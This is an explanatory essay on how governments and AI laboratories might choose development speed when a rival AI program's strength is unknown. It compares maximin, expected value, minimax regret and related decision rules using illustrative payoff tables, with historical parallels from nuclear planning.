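# Worst-case assumptions about rival AI programs: when they help and when they fuel racing

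## The decision: how fast to build when a rival's strength is unknown

A worst-case assumption about a rival AI program is a decision to act as if that program were as strong and as threatening as it could plausibly be. A rival program is another state's or company's effort to build advanced AI. For the United States government, the most important rival program is China's. For a leading laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic, it may be that of a competitor in the same city. Several states and companies are building these systems at the same time, and none of them can see clearly how far the others have got. Each must decide how fast to build and how much money, computing power and staff to give to safety work (the testing, monitoring and research that keep an AI system under its makers' control) before it knows how strong its rivals are.

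Decision theory and the study of arms races both apply to this choice. Decision theory compares rules for choosing when the result depends on facts the chooser does not know. The study of arms races covers what happens when the other side is choosing too. Their advice can conflict, because a precaution that looks sensible for one side may leave both worse off once both adopt it.

### Two harms

The first harm is that a rival's AI gives it decisive power, meaning a military, economic or political advantage that nobody else can undo. The likelihood of this depends partly on how the technology develops. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman discuss this in a Foreign Affairs essay, which the website Kritik Bakis reposted as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They think even a narrow lead could prove decisive if progress leads to superintelligence,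 which is AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself. They find the case for unlimited spending at the frontier much weaker if progress is uneven and runs into limits.

The second harm is a shared disaster, an AI accident or loss of control that hurts every party, whoever caused it. A 2019 essay in Foreign Affairs argued that each country was in less danger from falling behind than from the perception of a race, which could "prompt everyone to rush to deploy unsafe AI systems". Miles Brundage makes a similar case in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers that the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned. He argues that developers cut corners because AI is hard to build safely and there are benefits to being first, and he thinks competition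 between companies is already having this effect.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, writes that holding back either deprives humanity of AI's potential benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, and that building too fast is reckless. Both fears appear throughout the 2026 debate on slowing AI, in which Amodei argued for pacing (holding development to a speed that safety work can match) and OpenAI's leaders proposed agreed limits on how far AI may surpass people, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

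Building faster reduces the risk of falling behind the rival but raises the risk of a shared disaster, and the balance depends on the rival's strength. Extra speed adds almost no protection against a weak rival and makes development considerably less safe, but it may add a lot of protection against a strong one. Slowing down only partly protects against a shared disaster, because the rival could cause one on its own. Knowing the rival's strength would therefore be very useful to the decider.

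### What the decider does not know

Economists have long distinguished risk from uncertainty, following Frank Knight's work in 1921. Under risk, the chances can be calculated, as they can for a roulette wheel or a large pool of insured houses. Under deep uncertainty, the decision-maker can list the possible states of the world but cannot defend probabilities for them. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, treat "ambiguity" and "Knightian uncertainty" as synonyms for deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, use the term more broadly, to include cases where analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, how the main forces in a problem relate to one another or how to value the results.

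Officials can still name a probability when uncertainty is deep, but one analyst may put the chance that the rival is ahead at 10 per cent and another at 50, and neither can show the other to be wrong. Such disputes are likely over AI because, as Sarah Kreps points out in the RAND collection, it has no visible indicators comparable to missile counts. The progress that matters is in datasets, private code and private computing clusters, which outsiders have trouble assessing.

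The list of states is also a choice. Dominitz and Manski warn that the decider's action can change markedly with the list, and that the list can be too narrow or too broad. Listing only one state expresses what Manski calls "incredible certitude", a firm belief without a credible foundation, while including every imaginable rival discards information the decider has. The choice of list matters a great deal for worst-case reasoning because it determines which state counts as the worst.

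Uncertainty about a rival's capability also differs from uncertainty about its intent. Capability is what the rival can build now or soon. Intent is whether it is trying to reach the frontier first and what it would do once there. Gardels writes in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* that the United States and the Soviet Union became fairly certain about both during the Cold War. Certainty about capability took time, however, as shown by the "missile gap", an imagined Soviet lead around 1960.

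Sullivan and Feldman ask two separate questions: whether catching up with a breakthrough is easy or hard, and whether China is racing for the frontier or putting its resources into adoption and imitation. Suppose superintelligence is possible and catching up is hard. If China is racing, they think Washington might have to consider a new Manhattan Project, the crash program that built the first atomic bomb. If China is not racing, the United States could restrain itself and let safety keep up. The advice is nearly reversed by a difference in China's intent, with no difference in the technology. They add that intent can change quickly, since China would probably switch to racing overnight if the United States reached superintelligence first. Capability usually changes more slowly because it depends on chips, power and trained people. Evidence that a rival lacks the means to race is therefore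 more informative than evidence that it is not racing today.

### When the rival is choosing too

In game theory, a game is a situation in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no party can do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Suppose two laboratories would both prefer that both go slowly, yet each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both then race, and because neither gains by stopping alone, they are stuck with an outcome that both dislike. This structure is known as the prisoner's dilemma. Kreps sees it in openness about AI progress, where a state that commits to transparency may be at a disadvantage if the other defects.

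Other games have two equilibria. If each laboratory prefers to go slowly when the other does and to race when the other races, then both going slowly and both racing can be stable. The outcome depends on what each believes about the other, and a mistaken belief can be enough to lead them to race, which is worse for both.

In a security dilemma, steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe and prompt it to respond. Kreps takes the idea from the political scientist Robert Jervis and puts ambiguity at its centre. A state that cannot tell a rival's defensive measures from offensive ones assumes the worst and expands its own capabilities. The rival then has the same trouble interpreting that expansion. In AI, this could happen even if neither government wants an advantage. One might build a large data centre to avoid falling behind, and the other, which can see the building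 but not what runs inside, might order a bigger one.

Kreps and Brundage disagree about how speed affects this loop. Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before very capable AI arrives, so moving through it quickly could be safer than lingering. Brundage holds that the fast pace is itself the danger. But Kreps's argument assumes that governments and companies can follow one another's progress at least moderately well, through means such as published evaluations or traces of how much computing power a developer uses. When a decision-maker cannot see a rival's progress, the argument supports efforts to learn more about it but gives little support to racing.

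### Assuming the worst and planning for it

A worst-case assumption means acting as if the most threatening state on the list were the true one. Contingency planning sounds similar but leads to quite different spending, because it means preparing a response to that state without acting as if it were already true.

The security writer Bruce Schneier attacks worst-case thinking, which he describes in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010) as picturing the most terrible result and then behaving "as if it were a certainty". He objects, among other things, that it considers only half of the costs and benefits, and that it can justify a position or its opposite, since people can imagine a terrible outcome both from building a nuclear plant and from not building it. Schneier was writing mainly about terrorism, but the second objection applies fairly well to AI, because fear of a strong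 rival favors building faster while fear of a shared disaster favors slowing down.

The advice to prepare is much harder to fault. Despite its title, *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) opens with an argument for contingency planning. Chorev and Predd write that nobody can know the exact path AI will take, that policymakers should weigh competing strategies "with humility and caution", and that leaders need to be ready to adapt their plans when events force them to. Sullivan and Feldman give similar advice. According to a summary of their essay by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's observatory, policymakers should identify a base case and then test their policies against more dangerous alternatives.

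A government that assumes the worst about a rival starts a crash program now, moves staff off safety work and accepts the accidents that follow. A government that plans for the worst instead drafts the legal powers for a crash program, protects its laboratories against theft, and writes down what evidence about the rival would trigger the program. If the rival turns out to be weak, the second government has wasted some planning, while the first has run a dangerous race with no serious competitor. But the plan may be worth little if the evidence arrives late or the program takes years to start. How much contingency planning can replace early action depends on how fast a lead can grow and how early anyone would notice it.

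### A payoff table

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, gives the example of a patient at risk of an illness. A doctor can watch and wait, or treat aggressively and accept the side effects. Recognising this trade-off is not enough to make the choice; the doctor also needs to know the relative size of the two harms. The same is true of deciding how fast to build when a rival AI program's strength is unknown, and a small table of values makes the trade-off explicit.

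The decider has three actions. Race means developing or deploying as fast as possible at the expense of safety work. Hedge means continuing to build while keeping a minimum of safety work that competitive pressure may not reduce. Slow means slowing down whatever the rival does. The columns show whether the rival is behind, level or ahead. Each entry is the value of the result to the decider, from 0 (worst) to 100 (best).

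| Action | Rival behind | Rival level | Rival ahead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Race | 50 | 45 | 30 |
| Hedge | 75 | 55 | 20 |
| Slow | 90 | 35 | 5 |

The numbers are illustrative, not measured. They already include the ordinary harms of haste, such as accidents, weak security and systems released before anyone understands them. An entry of 50 is therefore an average over good and bad outcomes.

If the rival is behind, the decider would have stayed in front at almost any speed. Slow scores 90 because a secure lead gives safety work time to catch up. It loses 10 points for delayed benefits and for the danger that remains even in careful work. Hedge scores 75 because its minimum of safety work removes much of the accident risk but not all of it. Race scores only 50 because it brings the full risk of rushing when the decider would have won anyway.

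When the rival is level with the decider, speed begins to matter. Slow falls to 35 because the rival will probably pull ahead while the decider waits. Race keeps the decider in contention and scores 45, a little less than against a weak rival, because the decider may now take the risks of haste and still lose. Hedge scores highest, at 55, because the decider gives up some speed but stays in contention and has fewer accidents.

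If the rival is ahead, every action scores poorly. Race gets 30, mostly for the chance of catching up or staying close enough to bargain. Hedge has less of that chance and gets 20. Slow lets the rival keep its lead and gets 5, just above the bottom of the scale, because the decider's caution cannot prevent the rival's domination or an accident in the rival's program.

Accident risk is included in the table's entries rather than given its own column because it depends on what the decider does. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that builders' choices change the size of the danger, and rejects the view of AI development as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. The decider cannot, however, change the rival's present strength. This layout treats the hazards of one's own program as better understood than the rival's progress, and anyone who doubts that should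 be suspicious of the Race row.

The table also assumes that the rival does not react. A real rival may see the decider race and race in return, which would move the decider from one column to another or change the numbers. The table therefore describes only a choice made without knowing the rival's strength, and including the rival's response would make it a game.

### Four rules for choosing

Before applying any rule, decision theorists discard dominated actions. An action is dominated if some other action does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. No action is dominated here, because Slow is best against a weak rival, Hedge against an equal and Race against a stronger one. The decider therefore needs a rule for weighing the states against one another.

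- Expected value multiplies each outcome by the probability of its state, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the highest total.
- Maximin, the formal rule for preparing for the worst, finds the lowest outcome of each action and picks the action whose lowest outcome is highest.
- Minimax regret measures, state by state, how far each action falls short of the best available action, and picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest.
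- Robust satisficing sets a minimum acceptable outcome and picks the action that still meets it under the widest range of errors in the decider's estimates.

Maximin differs slightly from a worst-case assumption. Maximin uses the worst state for each action separately, whereas a worst-case assumption uses one state for all of them. In this table the two give the same result, because a rival that is ahead is the worst state in every row. They could give different results if racing were most dangerous against an equal, say because two desperate programs would cause more accidents than one.

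Dominitz and Manski stress that decision theory does not show any of the first three rules to be the intelligent one. Each is a reasonable way to choose when no action is best in every case. Expected value has the longest history, but it needs probabilities that a decider under deep uncertainty cannot defend, and an advocate can make any of the three actions rank first by changing them. The other rules don't need probabilities, but they lead to different choices on these nine numbers.

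## The case for assuming the strongest possible rival

Maximin, the formal version of preparing for the worst, comes from the mathematician Abraham Wald, who set it out in a series of papers and then in the book *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). Wald pictured a statistician playing a game against nature, in which the statistician chooses a procedure and nature chooses the true state of the world. The statistician plans as though nature will choose the state in which that procedure performs worst. This assumption lets someone who has no probabilities for the possible states work out a guaranteed result, though Wald did not think nature was hostile.

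If v(a, s) is the value of action a in state s, the rule is:

choose the action a with the highest value of: min over s of v(a, s)

In the illustrative table, the lowest values are 30 for Race, 20 for Hedge and 5 for Slow, all in the column where the rival is ahead. A decider using maximin therefore chooses Race, which guarantees at least 30 however strong the rival turns out to be.

A worst-case guarantee is most valuable to a decision-maker who gets only one try. A government that misjudges a stronger rival may not get a second chance, so a strategy that would do well on average over many tries is of little use to it. Underestimating the rival may also be worse than overestimating it, since overestimating wastes money and causes needless accidents, while underestimating could permanently end a country's independence. And a rival program, unlike nature, is run by people who may hide their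 best systems and would be glad to see a competitor relax.

The possibility of hidden strength supports maximin less than it seems to. In 1928 John von Neumann proved a theorem that justifies the rule in two-player games where one side's gain is always the other's loss. An AI race is a different kind of game, because a shared disaster would hurt both sides and both might gain from going slowly. The rival also doesn't choose its present strength in response to the decider's choice. Concealment is a good reason to add stronger rivals to the list of possible states, but not to assume that the strongest one is real.

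### McNamara's conservative planner

Nuclear planners reasoned from worst cases for decades. Robert McNamara, then US secretary of defense, gave a classic statement of the approach in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He argued that estimates of an attacker's capabilities and intentions had to be conservative, and that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case, and having the ability to cope with it" (McNamara, 1967, *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*).

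McNamara planned for a full-scale surprise attack on American missiles, command posts, factories and cities. The forces that survived had to be able to destroy the attacker as a functioning society. This standard called for a very large arsenal. The weapons on alert alone numbered more than 2,200, although by McNamara's own figures, delivering 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

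McNamara believed, but was not certain, that the Soviet Union was not seriously seeking a first-strike capability, the power to destroy an opponent's means of retaliation. He called the question "in a sense" irrelevant because the United States would keep its retaliatory force either way. Worst-case planning is attractive in practice because planners who choose an action that is good enough against the most dangerous opponent don't have to settle which opponent they actually face.

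But McNamara required the worst case to be plausible, and he did not apply it to every form of defence. *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, a Pentagon synopsis of his views, contrasts his firmness about retaliation with his doubts about limiting damage at home, where he thought the main problem was uncertainty about the Soviet response. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he warned that a heavy missile defence would push Moscow to add enough missiles to cancel it out.

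Retaliation also required only a limited number of weapons. Once enough could survive an attack, another hundred added little. Speed in AI development has no obvious equivalent limit, so a government that assumes the strongest possible rival cannot easily tell how fast it needs to go. McNamara's speech is therefore a better precedent for protecting what a country already has than for a crash program.

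### What present-day defenders ask for

Of recent writings on AI strategy, Chorev and Predd's essay has the title closest to maximin. They write that before the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, policymakers could see many of the forces at work but mostly failed to plan for their "most challenging manifestations", and then had to scramble. Chorev and Predd want Washington to prepare for hard trade-offs over AI and to find practical steps it can take now, some of which may look unnecessary until a crisis comes. They think this advice applies to both optimists and pessimists about AI.

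All of this is contingency planning, though Chorev and Predd do want some early steps to "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness", which could mean building faster. They pair these with steps to reduce risk.

RAND runs crisis exercises of the kind this advice implies. In its "Day After AGI" series, participants play the president's senior security officials and recommend a response to an acute AI crisis. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. RAND's researchers are also looking for "no regret" investments, which would benefit societies even if a new risk never materialises. According to RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, the tools and plans for a crisis have to exist long before it arrives. People can prepare in all these ways without believing that the rival is ahead.

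A US congressional commission on China went much further in 2024 by calling for a "Manhattan Project-like" program to reach AGI. This proposal corresponds to the Race row of the table. A defender of maximin could support it without any evidence that China is ahead, because the rule requires only that China could be ahead. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) takes the opposite view, that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding such a race.

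Chinese leaders speak of worst cases more openly. In May 2023, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's National Security Commission, "We must adhere to bottom-line thinking and worst-case-scenario thinking." Bottom-line thinking is a party phrase for working out the worst outcome in advance and preparing to withstand it. Xi was speaking about national security in general. Freymann and Halem, who quote him in the Hoover Institution's *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025), cite the remark as a sign of preparation for a war over Taiwan. The same meeting discussed AI, but as something for the state to govern better, according to PBS's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures*. Officials also apply the phrase to the economy. *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*, a Chinese article published in translation by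 Sinocism, urges them to estimate difficulties more fully and think harder about risks while keeping development going.

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, has come closer to addressing rival AI programs. In an April 2026 editorial, he named six categories of threat. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists the great-power technology contest among them, alongside espionage, separatism and foreign-backed subversion. Chen treated military AI as a key front in that contest, as MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) reported. But he was discussing readiness for threats. He did not tell Chinese developers to build as if the strongest imaginable American program already existed, and an American planner who took his statements as proof of a Chinese sprint would be reading too much into them.

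### When preparing for the worst makes most sense

The case for maximin is strongest when losses are irreversible, preparation is cheap and the preparation does not threaten the rival.

If a country that falls behind can catch up by copying the leader's methods, it loses some years of influence but can wait for evidence. If the leader can lock in its position, late evidence is useless. The length of the warning matters too. McNamara cautioned in the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that some possible Soviet programs might stay hidden until about three years before their deployment in significant force. Three years is long enough to develop a response, but an AI lead that grew within months would leave far less time, which is a reason to prepare earlier. Irreversibility does not always favor speed, however, because a disaster that harmed both countries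 could be just as permanent.

Some preparations cost little next to a national crash program, such as protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained AI system) from theft, drafting emergency powers and rehearsing a crisis. But the blog essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that a measure against one bad scenario can make another more likely. For example, restricting the best models to governments and trusted parties reduces some dangers but adds to the concentration of power.

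A crash program also gives a rival an obvious reason to start one of its own, whereas better locks and rehearsed plans take nothing away from the rival.

Preparation with little downside can change which option is best under maximin. RAND's *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, an outline on military planning, advises planners who face many uncertainties to invent strong, flexible systems instead of only comparing the ones they have. In the table, this means adding a row. Suppose a government follows Hedge but also prepares a crash program that it could start in weeks. The preparation lowers the result by 1 point when the rival is behind or level, but raises it from 20 to 35 against a stronger rival, so the new row is 74, 54 and 35.

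Under maximin, the prepared version of Hedge is now the best choice, because its lowest value is 5 points above Race's. These figures are illustrative, like the others, and a plan that took years to carry out would not achieve them. Still, a government that follows maximin should compare racing with the best preparation it could make, whereas many arguments for racing compare it only with doing nothing.

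### Harsanyi's objection

In a 1975 critique of the philosopher John Rawls, the economist John Harsanyi attacked maximin. He imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious, badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Since the plane might crash, the worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death. Maximin therefore requires taking the New York job, however good the Chicago job is and however safe the flight, just as it would rule out ever crossing a street.

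The table has the same problem. Suppose the chances are 0.80 that the rival is behind, 0.15 that it is level and 0.05 that it is ahead.

| Action | Lowest value | Expected value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Race | 30 | 48.25 |
| Hedge | 20 | 69.25 |
| Slow | 5 | 77.50 |

Maximin reverses the ranking and selects Race. Compared with Slow, Race gains 25 points if the rival is ahead and 10 if it is level, but loses 40 in the much more likely case that the rival is behind. Weighted by probability, the gains total 2.75 points and the loss is 32. Maximin would still select Race if the chance of a stronger rival were one in a million.

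The conclusion does not depend on exact probabilities. A defender can fairly object to a figure like 0.05, since the decider turned to maximin because nobody knows these probabilities. But Race has the highest expected value only if the chance that the rival is ahead exceeds the chance that it is level plus two and a half times the chance that it is behind. That requires the rival to be more likely than not to be ahead. A decider who is confident that the rival's chance of being ahead is no more than half can therefore rule out racing on these payoffs without estimating the exact probabilities.

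Another defence is that the table understates how bad defeat would be, since domination by a hostile power might be far worse than a 5 or a 20. The decider can account for this in the expected-value calculation by lowering those entries. If the probabilities stayed the same and Race were still worth 30 against a stronger rival, Race would have the highest expected value only if Hedge fell below −400 and Slow below −580 in that column. This defence therefore requires believing both that defeat would be catastrophic and that racing would largely prevent it. The second belief is much harder to defend when the rival already has the lead.

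Rawls, whose theory Harsanyi was criticising, agreed that maximin is not a suitable general guide to uncertain choices. He defended it only when the chooser has reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and would face intolerable outcomes under the alternatives. He took these conditions from the economist William Fellner.

The condition about probabilities clearly holds for deciders who cannot see a rival's program. The condition about gains does not, because 30 is a bad outcome and 90 is a very good one. Slow's 5 may meet the condition about intolerable outcomes, but if Hedge's 20 is intolerable, Race's 30 is hardly safe. Rawls's defence would fit a different table, in which racing prevented a disaster that nothing else could and going slowly brought only modest benefits. Supporters of a crash program need to show that the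 real situation looks like that.

### Which rivals belong on the list

Maximin uses no probabilities, but its result depends heavily on which scenarios officials include. If they leave out the stronger rival, the lowest values become 45 for Race, 55 for Hedge and 35 for Slow, and the rule selects Hedge. If they include only the weaker rival, it selects Slow.

Adding rivals to the table can also change the answer, sometimes toward slowing down. If a rival is so far ahead that racing cannot catch it and only adds accidents, Race might be worth 2, Hedge 3 and Slow 4. With this column in the table, maximin picks Slow. Racing has an advantage against a rival that is ahead but within reach, but not against one that is too far ahead to catch. Assuming the strongest possible rival is therefore an unreliable argument for racing, even under maximin.

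McNamara's word "plausible" would exclude such an extreme case, but judging plausibility means judging likelihood, which maximin was supposed to avoid. A plausibility test also makes policy depend on small differences in probability. If officials set the threshold at 1 per cent, they would base national policy on a rival with a 1.1 per cent chance of existing but ignore one with a 0.9 per cent chance.

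Military analysts ran into this difficulty long before AI. RAND's outline raises the question of how to define the "worst" contingency when comparing bombers based overseas with bombers based at home. An enemy attack, bad weather or a political break with the host country could each put the overseas bases out of use, and each requires a different remedy.

Lists of AI dangers also differ between governments and change quickly. In a September 2026 essay, Chen Yixin ranked damage to social stability first and cyberthreats second, and did not mention human extinction (Catherine Thorbecke, *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, The Straits Times, 2026). Two months later the party journal Qiushi warned that AI could threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). A government that strictly followed maximin might have had to rewrite its policy between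 the two articles, although the technology had changed little.

This sensitivity leaves room for abuse. Officials who already want a crash program can add an alarming enough rival to the list and use the rule to justify the program. Manski calls choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined result "conflating science and advocacy". He also criticises scientists for picking one hypothesis, often the simplest, from several that fit the evidence equally well. Assuming the worst case means doing the same with the most frightening hypothesis. In the essay that Kritik Bakis reposted, Sullivan and Feldman similarly argue that confident AI policy proposals rest on hidden assumptions about which future is coming, and that strategies built on a mistaken assumption could cause the United States to lose its lead.

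### The worst of a range of probabilities

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a more moderate form of maximin in 1989. To use their rule, a decision-maker specifies a set of probabilities that the evidence allows, which requires less information than calculating expected value but more than applying Wald's rule.

A puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg shows why someone might plan for the worst case. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 balls, red and black, in unknown proportions. Drawing the right colour pays $100. Many people prefer the first urn whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability for the second urn can explain this, because red and black cannot both have less than an even chance there. The preference does make sense if people think the share of red in the second urn could be anything from 40 to 60 per cent and judge each bet by its worst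 case. A bet on either colour is then worth $50 in the first urn and $40 in the second.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule works in the same way. For each action, the decider calculates the expected value under every set of probabilities that the evidence allows, and keeps the lowest. It then picks the action whose lowest expected value is highest:

choose the action a with the highest value of: min over p in C of Σ p(s) v(a, s)

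Here C is the set of admissible probability distributions, p is one of them, and the sum runs over the states. The rule is ordinary expected value if C contains a single distribution, and Wald's maximin if C contains every possible distribution.

To apply it to the table, suppose that the rival is either behind or ahead, and that the evidence limits the chance of "ahead" to at most a. Every action does worse against a stronger rival, so its expected value is lowest when that chance equals a. The lowest expected values are therefore 50 − 20a for Race, 75 − 55a for Hedge and 90 − 85a for Slow.

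| Cap on the chance that the rival is ahead | Race | Hedge | Slow | Best action |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.20 | 46 | 64 | 73 | Slow |
| 0.50 | 40 | 47.5 | 47.5 | Hedge or Slow |
| 0.60 | 38 | 42 | 39 | Hedge |
| 0.80 | 34 | 31 | 22 | Race |
| 1.00 | 30 | 20 | 5 | Race |

Slow is best while the cap, a, is below 0.50. Hedge is best from there to about 0.71, where its value of 75 − 55a equals Race's 50 − 20a, and Race is best above that. If one analyst estimates 10 per cent and another estimates 50, the government can treat the whole range as admissible, which puts the cap at 0.50. Slow and Hedge then tie at 47.5 and Race gets 40, so the government can reject racing without deciding which analyst is right.

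The thresholds depend on the payoffs. If racing against a stronger rival scored 45 instead of 30, Race would become the best choice as soon as the cap passed 0.50, and Hedge would never be the only best choice. Two governments with the same intelligence could therefore disagree because they expect different results from a crash program.

Critics can also say that the rule is still too pessimistic because it uses only the bad end of the range. It treats a range of 10 to 50 per cent the same as one of 49 to 50. In 1951, Leonid Hurwicz suggested weighing the best and worst possibilities together. His approach is less pessimistic, but it requires a weight for optimism that may be as hard to justify as a probability.

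Officials who want to race can still argue for a high cap, but they would have much more to prove. Under Wald's rule, they need only say that a stronger rival is possible, which is nearly always true. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, on these payoffs, they must argue that the evidence cannot rule out a 71 per cent chance that the rival is already ahead. Facts about the rival's chips, electricity and staff can count against that claim.

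## The case for minimising the largest regret

Maximin judges an action by its worst result, even when no other action would have done better. The statistician Leonard Savage found this too pessimistic. In *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), a review of Wald's book, he suggested measuring each action against the best one available in the same state of the world. The economist Jürg Niehans had reached the same idea independently in 1948.

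An action's regret in a given state is its shortfall from the best action there, and minimax regret picks the action whose largest regret is smallest:

regret of a in s = (max over d of v(d, s)) − v(a, s)

choose the action a with the lowest value of: max over s of the regret of a in s

Here d runs over all the available actions, and v is the value of an action in a state, as before. The name is slightly misleading because, as Renou and Schlag (2008) stress in *Minimax regret and strategic uncertainty*, the rule does not rest on emotion. By contrast, Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin (2026), in *Regret in Games*, model regret as a feeling that people try to avoid.

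### The regrets in the payoff table

In the illustrative table, the best action is Slow if the rival is behind (worth 90), Hedge if it is level (55) and Race if it is ahead (30). The regret for each entry is the best value in its column minus that entry.

| Action | Rival behind | Rival level | Rival ahead | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Race | 40 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Hedge | 15 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
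| Slow | 0 | 20 | 25 | 25 |

The rule picks Hedge, whose largest regret is 15. However strong the rival turns out to be, a decider who hedges will end up within 15 points of the best score possible with perfect knowledge.

Maximin picks Race from the same numbers because every action does worst in the last column, against a stronger rival, and Race scores highest there, with 30. Racing against a weak rival scores 50, which is 40 points less than the best action would score. Maximin ignores that loss because 50 is still above Race's minimum, while minimax regret counts it. Slow scores only 5 against a stronger rival, but its regret there is just 25 because even the best action scores 30.

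For the same reason, hopeless states have little influence on minimax regret. Adding a rival too far ahead to catch switched the maximin choice from Race to Slow, but the regrets against that rival are only 2 for Race, 1 for Hedge and 0 for Slow, so Hedge is still the minimax-regret choice. Adding a frightening state changes that choice only if some actions do much better than others in that state.

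Renou and Schlag give an extreme example of the contrast. With the variable in their example set to 100, one option has payoffs of 0, 100 and 49.5 in three states, and another has payoffs of 0.01, 1 and 50. Maximin favours the second option because its lowest payoff is 0.01 higher, but that option's largest regret is 99, compared with 0.5 for the first.

Hedge does not win for every set of payoffs, however. If racing against a stronger rival were worth more than 60, Hedge's largest regret would exceed 40 and the rule would pick Race. The rule would also pick Race, with its payoff still at 30, if defeat were bad enough to put both Hedge and Slow below −10 in that column. Under expected value, with a 5 per cent chance that the rival was ahead, Hedge and Slow had to be hundreds of points lower for Race to win. A supporter of a crash program who thinks that racing would avert a catastrophe can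 therefore argue for it much more easily under minimax regret than under expected value.

### Manski's argument

Charles Manski has defended minimax regret since at least 2004, mainly for medicine and public policy. He favours the rule because the largest regret measures how far a choice could fall short of the best one, and so how much a decision-maker could lose through ignorance. Maximin does not measure this, because the worst outcome it considers may be unavoidable.

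Manski compares the rules using two medical treatments whose results are known only within a range. Suppose, with figures added here for illustration, that between 50 and 70 per cent of patients would recover under watchful waiting and between 40 and 90 per cent under aggressive treatment. Under maximin, everyone gets watchful waiting, even if the planner can divide the patients, because its lowest possible recovery rate is higher. But watchful waiting could turn out 40 percentage points worse than aggressive treatment, while aggressive treatment could turn out at most 30 points worse than waiting. Under minimax regret, everyone therefore gets aggressive treatment if the patients must be treated alike. If they can be divided, four in seven get aggressive treatment and the rest get watchful waiting, which cuts the largest regret to about 17 points.

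Manski's argument may not apply to AI laboratories, because it assumes that one patient's treatment does not affect another's. If a government slowed half of the laboratories and let the rest race, the danger might not halve, since one reckless laboratory could cause a disaster for everyone.

Minimax regret can also take account of imperfect evidence. Medical trials conventionally fix the chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment at 5 per cent and the chance of wrongly rejecting one at 10 to 20 per cent, however much harm each mistake would do. Manski instead multiplies the chance of each mistake by the loss it causes, which gives an expected regret. In the table, racing by mistake against a weak rival has a regret of 40 points, and slowing by mistake against a stronger one has a regret of 25. Suppose the decision-maker knows that the rival is not level, and acts on an intelligence report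 that is wrong a third of the time in either direction. The expected regrets are then about 13 and 8, both below Hedge's largest regret of 15. On these payoffs, acting on even a poor report is better than hedging without one, provided the report arrives in time.

Dominitz and Manski apply these ideas to artificial superintelligence, though not to races between developers. They ask whether AI will outdo people at making decisions from incomplete data, and they see no sign that current systems are on course to do so. One of their examples is US election polling in May 2024, when fewer than 1.4 per cent of people responded and 54.4 per cent of those who did supported Donald Trump. Without assumptions about those who did not respond, Trump's true support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent. Polling more people in the same way would not have narrowed that range.

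Estimates of a rival AI program have a similar weakness. The models a laboratory releases may not resemble the ones it keeps back, so studying more releases may reveal little about its hidden work. Other evidence, such as chip purchases or electricity use, could help more.

Dominitz and Manski find minimax regret appealing, but they do not say that it is the right rule for AI policy. They leave it to the decision-maker to value the outcomes, and they allow that a different form of intelligence might one day find a clear way to choose among the rules. Manski also accepts that someone who uses minimax regret can call a choice reasonable but not optimal, and that the rule covers only the states of the world that the decision-maker has listed.

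### Lopsided regrets

Minimax regret picks the middle course in the table because the possible mistakes on either side are fairly similar in size. It gave a much less moderate answer on climate policy. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) assembled 100 models of the economy and the climate, found the best policy for each, and calculated the regret of every policy under every model.

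The winning policy ended net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050, sooner than about 80 per cent of the candidates. The policy that maximised expected welfare, with all the models given equal probability, took nearly thirty years longer. The difference arose because emitting too much could be much worse than emitting too little. For an error of about 500 billion tonnes of carbon, the largest regret from emitting too much was about fifteen times the largest regret from emitting too little.

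The rule could give an equally one-sided answer to someone making decisions about AI. It would lean toward Race if they believed that defeat would be permanent and that racing would prevent it, and away from it if they believed that racing could cause a permanent disaster.

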